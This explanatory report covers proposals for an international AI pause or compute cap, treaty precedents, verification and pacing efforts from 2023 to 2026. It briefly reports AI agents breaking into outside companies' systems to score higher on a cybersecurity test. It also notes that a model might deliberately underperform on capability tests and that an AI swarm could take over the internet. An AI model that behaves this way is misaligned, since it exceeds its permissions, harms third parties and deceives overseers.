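# A coordinated international pause or compute cap that delays transformative AI

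## What a pause or compute cap would stop, and what it would leave

An international pause on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement among governments to stop making the most powerful AI systems more capable, while people keep using existing systems. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation ("compute") anyone may use to train one AI system. Governments have adopted neither, though researchers have drafted both in some detail. Most supporters want time, mainly to learn how to control AI that outperforms people and to let laws and institutions catch up. Opponents object that either measure would delay medical and economic benefits, and that one party might sign an agreement and then secretly break it.

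The debate over a pause often refers to two milestones, transformative AI and superintelligence. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Those effects depend on how many firms and public bodies use AI, and how well. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at all intellectual tasks. The term describes what a system can do, so it would apply even to a system that sits in one laboratory and that nobody outside has heard of.

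Delaying superintelligence therefore need not delay AI's transformation of society, or vice versa. If governments halted the training of new models, existing ones could still spread through the economy, become cheaper to run and gain better software around them. If those models are good enough, that alone might transform the economy, even if superintelligence came no closer. Conversely, strict licensing of AI in hospitals, courts and schools would slow the change in society but would not stop a laboratory from training a superintelligence.

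### Data, algorithms and computation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Skilled people supply and combine them. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, developers run data such as text from the internet through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve. Training takes more arithmetic than any other stage of development. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes little arithmetic per answer, but a company with many users needs many chips for it.

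A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, and a training run's FLOP count is the total number it performs. A rule of thumb for language models is about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total is a fair proxy for how capable the model will be, but a weaker one for how dangerous it will be.

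FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulatory proposals often use figures such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPS from 200,000 Nvidia chips. At its theoretical peak, Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours. A thousand of the same chips would need nearly four months, and a single chip more than three centuries. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nobody reaches 10²⁵ FLOP by accident or on a handful of machines, so a limit at that level can leave most universities and small firms unaffected.

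Most of the chips in Colossus were H100s. Analysts often express computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

### Why large training runs are hard to hide

A government can count chips, track them and refuse to sell them because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute because of this difference and because the installations are so large. Colossus, for example, had about $7 billion worth of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. An owner cannot easily hide that much power use from the electricity company, or hide the building from satellites.

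The supply of chips also depends on very few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips for AI training. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. A few governments acting together can therefore decide who gets advanced chips, at least until a country they shut out builds its own supply chain.

Research on algorithms leaves much less of a trace. Sastry and colleagues note that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, came from work that used about the usual amount of data and compute for its time. A small team with a modest cluster could make a similar advance during a pause, and inspectors might hear of it only if the team published.

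Even large AI supercomputers can escape public notice. Pilz and colleagues, working from public sources, estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. An inspectorate therefore could not rely on company announcements and would need sales records for the chips. The same researchers expect power shortages to push companies towards spreading one training run over several locations, each less conspicuous than a single giant site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work on site alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, with the right to question employees and examine the hardware. This would make an unapproved run very difficult at a declared site, but intelligence services would have to find undeclared ones.

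Computing power is concentrated in two countries, which would make a cap easier. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States accounts for about 75 per cent of total performance and China for 15, so the two governments could together cover nine tenths of it. This largely explains why so many proposals start with them.

### A halt, a cap and a rising ceiling

Under a full halt, nobody may make a frontier system more capable by any route, but existing models stay in use. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes one way to enforce this. The group wrote its proposals for American regulation but thinks they are promising for an international agreement too. Companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers and leave idle whatever they could not sell, so no chips would remain for training. The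 group concedes that companies might use the permitted work to stockpile training data, and that human engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run the models.

A halt also has to deal with models that companies have finished but not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the leading companies hold internal models stronger than any public model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) If companies may release those models after the agreement starts, the public would see AI improve well into the pause. Companies would still have the models if the agreement barred their release, so it would also have to settle who may use them and for what.

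Under a fixed compute cap, developers may keep training new models as long as no single run exceeds a set number of FLOP. Existing models stay in use, including those above the cap unless the agreement orders their withdrawal. Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed cap over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, then after ten years a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that would have taken about 10²⁸ FLOP at the start, since ten halvings reduce the requirement by a factor of about a thousand. Better chips don't change the legal limit, but they make it possible for more people to carry out a run that exceeds it.

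Al Ramiah and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to outdate any fixed threshold soon. They want an expert panel to revise it regularly, adjusting it when a new model uses less computation to match the previous best on a broad set of capability tests. The European Union's AI Act is a partial precedent, since it lets the European Commission update the law's FLOP thresholds without full parliamentary approval. However, those thresholds trigger closer scrutiny of a model, which a government will accept more readily than a tighter prohibition.

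A capability ceiling limits the result of training. The parties agree how capable AI may be, test models against that level, and raise it in steps when they judge it safe. Models below the ceiling stay in use and better ones follow at each step, so this form gives up the least of AI's benefits. It depends heavily on good measurement. AI Futures Project suggests a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and warns that a company might make its model underperform on purpose. Auditors could check for hidden ability by training the model further on the skill in question. Timing is a harder problem, because a developer learns how capable a model is only during or after training. A ceiling therefore probably also needs a compute limit to keep developers from overshooting it.

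### AI in December 2026

METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, they found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

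AI now also speeds up its own development. METR, which had access to internal data, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was improving its models at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research. The uncertainty range is wide, at about 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine only part of the reasoning.

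The same models do worse where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. A model with a 27-hour time horizon is thus some way from being able to replace a person for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work and not just the automatic tests.

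The date of a freeze still matters a great deal. The early-2026 analysis *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold more recently. Extrapolating back from one hour in March 2025 at the slower rate puts the horizon at about seven minutes in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. A freeze then would have left systems that could do a few minutes of a programmer's work, whereas a freeze now would leave systems that often finish several working days of it and that companies can run in thousands of copies. The horizon is now more than two hundred times as long, though that ratio is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

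A late freeze also leaves behind AI that is good at AI research, which could weaken the freeze. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort yields more capable AI. A compute cap acts on the middle step, where labour adds to research effort. If new methods need large experiments, or prove useful only in ever larger training runs, research under a cap will slow down however many AI researchers are at work.

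Davidson counts the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the strongest version of this bottleneck view, because research labour accelerated there while the growth of compute did not. But compute bottlenecks could appear later, and Davidson thinks the question "still could go either way". The doubling is even weaker evidence about a pause, because Anthropic's stock of chips kept growing at the old rate, whereas under a pause a company's stock, or its largest permitted training run, would stop growing.

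To address this loop, AI Futures Project proposes letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Auditors would then have to inspect what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

### What any such agreement has to settle

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective every year unless the parties tighten it, and each tightening needs the consent of governments that may have changed since the signing. An agreement with an end date avoids that problem, but it also encourages everyone to prepare for its expiry.

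Who could break the limit also matters. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a unilateral slowdown does not work, because a state that slows down alone gives ground to a rival that does not. In an agreement between two states, each needs good reason to believe that the other is complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far verification can provide that confidence. Rival governments are the most obvious parties that might break the limit, but after some years of algorithmic progress, a company or a small group with a few thousand chips might also be able to break it.

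When the limit ended, companies could immediately switch the chips they had bought to serve customers over to training (a hardware overhang), so a decade of slow progress might be followed by a year of very fast progress. During that decade, people would still face pandemics, nuclear weapons, poverty and climate change, with AI perhaps not much more capable than when the agreement was signed. Donors and governments that had expected much better AI to take over some of the work on these problems would have to plan without it.

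## How long treaties on dangerous technology have lasted

International agreements have limited battleships, nuclear weapons, missile defences and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, some of them for decades, but no treaty has restricted anything quite like AI. The table gives the dates of seven such agreements. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines all of them except the Iran deal as models for an AI agreement and considers START perhaps the closest.

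| Agreement | In force | Duration | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 years | Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | 56 years so far | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 years | The United States withdrew |
| START | 1994–2009 | 15 years | Term ran out, successor followed |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 years | Term ran out, no successor |
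| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 in full | 2 years | The United States withdrew, then Iran exceeded the limits |
| Montreal Protocol | since 1989 | 37 years so far | Still in force, now wider |

### Warships and missiles

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of their large warships. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers would find out about an extra one long before it could fight. Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice but hardly mattered.

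Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the signatories spent less on large warships for over a decade but kept competing in other weapons. Any party could end the treaty from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan's government no longer accepted a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's, and it gave notice in 1934. According to Finke, several parties had broken the treaty in spirit or outright before it ended. Battleships remained easy to count, so better monitoring would probably not have saved the treaty.

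The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if either could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more. Each could defend two sites, later only one, and each watched the other by satellite. Talks on freezing missile forces had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellite surveillance had improved. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once, which probably widened the treaty's support in Washington. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, a decade after the Soviet collapse, to build defences against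 smaller states.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991. The treaty cut their long-range nuclear forces and let each side inspect the other's bases. It survived the Soviet Union's collapse and ran its full 15 years. Its successor, New START, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads for each side and had an initial term of ten years. In 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended it by five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*.

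New START allowed no second extension. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of non-compliance. The full system of checks therefore worked for only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without any legally binding restrictions on their nuclear forces (Woolf, 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. As of July, Woolf saw no negotiations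 on a successor. In November, however, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### Nuclear weapons in more hands

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea withdrew in 2003, the only member to do so.

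The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally had a 25-year term, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It no longer needs a renewal vote, so it stays in force even when its members fail to agree at a review conference. The latest conference deadlocked over Iran in May 2026, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

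The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 lasted a much shorter time. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and enriched uranium for 10 to 15 years, and the other parties lifted sanctions. Inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives for a nuclear bomb. Critics called this a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspections there would also have shown the United States what to bomb in a future war, so Iran might never have accepted a deal that included them. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when a new American president abandoned the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

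### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and industry. The limits were firm and became stricter over time, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Governments report their own figures, and scientists can check the total by measuring the chemicals in the air.

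Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Smugglers bought CFCs where they were still legal and sold them to people with old refrigerators and car air conditioners. In Miami in the mid-1990s, CFCs were reportedly the most valuable contraband after cocaine. Illegal production came later. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The treaty survived several years of cheating because the amounts were small compared with the original production and the damage was slow.

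Manufacturers had replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol widened the treaty with the Kigali Amendment, agreeing to phase down HFCs too, using the institutions they already had.

### Why openness can be dangerous

States rarely agree not to arm, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is often the obstacle, because inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. They find fear of cheating an incomplete explanation, since a state could always let the other side inspect it.

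Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the first state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and all of it can go to rewarding compliance. G is how much more the cheating state gets from succeeding than from being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

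Monitoring must become much closer as cheating becomes faster. For example, with invented values of 20 for S, 100 for G and 1 for k, the other side must detect at least 39 per cent of secret efforts if each has a 10 per cent chance of success per period. If that chance doubles and nothing else changes, the required detection rate rises to 94 per cent.

Inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying, so there may be no level of inspection that is good enough. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But letting them in could have endangered Saddam, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American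 officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it still had weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003.

In the 1930s Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces, partly because they would have revealed the poor state of its military stocks, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Negotiators have sometimes got round the problem by accepting less intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, until American officials realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed less access. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. At other times governments have left out whatever they could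 not agree to inspect. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required the inspections.

### Why states comply

No court or police force can make a state keep a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore models agreements that enforce themselves, in which each member does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. In these models, agreements often improve little on what countries would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) disagrees in the case of the Montreal Protocol. It compares the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and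 concludes that the treaty had a real effect.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, all at once. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did none of these. The United States stayed out, and Canada and Japan then demanded easier terms as a condition of joining. Canada joined, but by 2005 it was emitting 30 per cent more than its target allowed. Even if every member had complied, global emissions would have kept rising.

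The threat of retaliation can get a country to comply with trade rules. The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002. The European Union won a case against them at the World Trade Organization and prepared its own tariffs on American goods such as Florida's citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more expensive with each new member. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them could expect to sell the replacements. Complying cost little, and for some companies it was profitable. The NPT also rewards its members, with civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are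 not building bombs.

The superpowers cooperated partly out of fear. Woolf dates the start of their cooperation to the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both had seen how close a nuclear war could come. They also had a common interest in staying ahead of other countries, and Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

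### Battleships, CFCs and chips

The Washington treaty was easy to check because battleships are hard to hide, and so are large AI data centres. The United States and China might also like an agreement that kept other countries behind them. They and the few countries that control the chip industry could copy the Montreal Protocol by selling advanced chips only to countries that join, although Barrett warns that strong trade penalties may not be credible or legitimate.

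But a data centre, unlike a battleship, can serve millions of civilian customers. Daley points out that the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking its training runs could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how its best laboratory works. Chips that prove how much they have computed, without revealing the computation itself, might solve this problem, much as the sensor at the missile factory did, but Daley considers such methods unproven against a hostile state.

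Coe and Vaynman mention a deal that the major powers could have made between the world wars, a ban on manufacturing any motor vehicles, civilian or military. Spies could have verified it, but it would have eliminated cars and lorries along with tanks. A full halt to frontier AI is somewhat similar, because it forbids useful new models along with dangerous ones. Existing models would stay in use, so the sacrifice would be smaller at first and grow with each year of missed improvements. CFCs had replacements that did the same job, but there is no comparable substitute for a more capable AI.

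The technology being limited would also keep changing. A CFC molecule does the same harm in 2026 as in 1987, but the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model every year. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, λ rises, so an inspection system that was adequate at the signing may be inadequate five years later. The Kigali Amendment shows that members can extend a limit when the technology shifts, but it came almost three decades after the original treaty, and an AI agreement would have to adapt within a year or two.

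Cheating would also be harder to undo. The ozone layer could absorb a few years of illegal CFC production, whereas a few months of illegal training could yield a model that its owner can copy and keep. Daley therefore wants checks that work during a training run. Daley also doubts that the strategic logic of Cold War agreements applies to AI. Those agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it could not win, but a country that expects AI to give it a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to stop.

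### Ten, twenty or fifty years

Six of the seven agreements lasted at least ten years, and three lasted at least twenty. Only the NPT has lasted more than fifty, though the Montreal Protocol could reach fifty in 2039. Even if these few cases were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true twenty-year survival rate would run from 10 to 82 per cent. They are also all agreements that governments concluded, and most ideas for arms control never get that far.

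An agreement between the United States and China would most resemble the four treaties in which rival great powers limited their own forces. Those lasted 13, 15, 15 and 30 years. The NPT is less comparable because it let the strongest states keep their weapons, and the Montreal Protocol is less comparable because its members had cheap alternatives. The record is therefore fair evidence that a limit could last ten years. Of the four treaties, only the ABM Treaty lasted at least twenty years, and none lasted fifty.

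A treaty's duration can also overstate its success. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it.

A limit can last fifty years even if no single treaty does. The two nuclear superpowers restrained their long-range forces for most of the period from 1972 to 2026 through a series of treaties and informal understandings. A fifty-year limit on AI would probably take the same form. With 15-year terms, it would need three renewals, and if each had an 80 per cent chance, the limit would have about an even chance of lasting. These odds are only illustrative, because there have been too few renewals to estimate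 the real ones.

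## Pauses called for and tried between 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

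No leading laboratory announced a halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 yet, but it kept building on GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, but the declaration set no limits on AI development.

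Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that models then could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. That is a fair objection to a pause for research, but legislators could also have used the six months.

The Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

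The second appeal would forbid less than the first, since developers could keep improving AI that fell short of superintelligence. But the ban could last far longer, because it had two conditions for being lifted and no end date. The statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). These measures restricted the use of finished models, not training.

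*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement with 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. These tools would make a later slowdown possible, but the statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

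In an accident at OpenAI, a swarm of the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

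Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices.
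2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step needs help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean a halt to training. AI Futures Project uses the word more broadly, to mean any control over when AI above a given capability level appears in a given jurisdiction.

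Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Microsoft's chief executive also agreed with Amodei, Parekh reports, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. The endorsements were short posts without numbers or dates, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

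On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. In the essay, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

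### How much time the delays buy

AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small because only pretraining is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods, and the run can use what they learn when it starts in January.

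Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic could lose its place at the front with a six-week delay while the world would still get dangerous AI at almost the same time.

Waiting periods do more, because they slow the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this with AI Futures Project's model and found that the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

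| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |

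These estimates all come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that the ranges around the medians for the 60- to 90-day wait are wide. They also assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress, while Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait only as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop altogether and considers the promise tiny. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the decisive level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks.

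### Moving computing power away from research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of AI Futures Project, proposes a stronger measure that would still let companies earn money from their chips. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, which includes training better models, running experiments, preparing data, and running AI systems that help with any of these. In the paper's example of a company without a limit, this work uses 64 per cent of computing power and serving customers uses 19 per cent. Most of the computing power freed by the limit would go to customers, and some to safety research and programs that detect misuse.

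The company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours it used and who ran it. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by one year. The cap works by cutting an input to AI development. A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows why a year is plausible. Going from 64 to 15 per cent cuts the computing power for capabilities research by a factor of about 4.3. Suppose that the company's total computing power triples every year, and that the explosion starts once capabilities research has used a fixed amount of computation, which would take one year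 without a cap. With the cap it takes T years, where

3ᵀ − 1 = 4.3 × (3¹ − 1)

T is about 2.1, so the delay is about one year. If the explosion were six months away, the same cap would delay it by nine or ten months. The calculation leaves out algorithmic progress by human researchers, which would shorten the delay.

A company could also cheat by renting chips elsewhere and leaving them out of the log, or by labelling capabilities research as safety research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method could not withstand determined cheating, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. They also say that a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place, such as their group's Plan A or the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research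 Institute (MIRI).

### Washington and Beijing

The Chinese foreign ministry responded twice to Amodei's September essay but did not accept a slowdown in either statement. On 14 September, a spokesperson said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). On 15 September, the same spokesperson called for prompt action to strengthen safeguards and keep AI from "getting out of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and had just published a new version of its safety framework.

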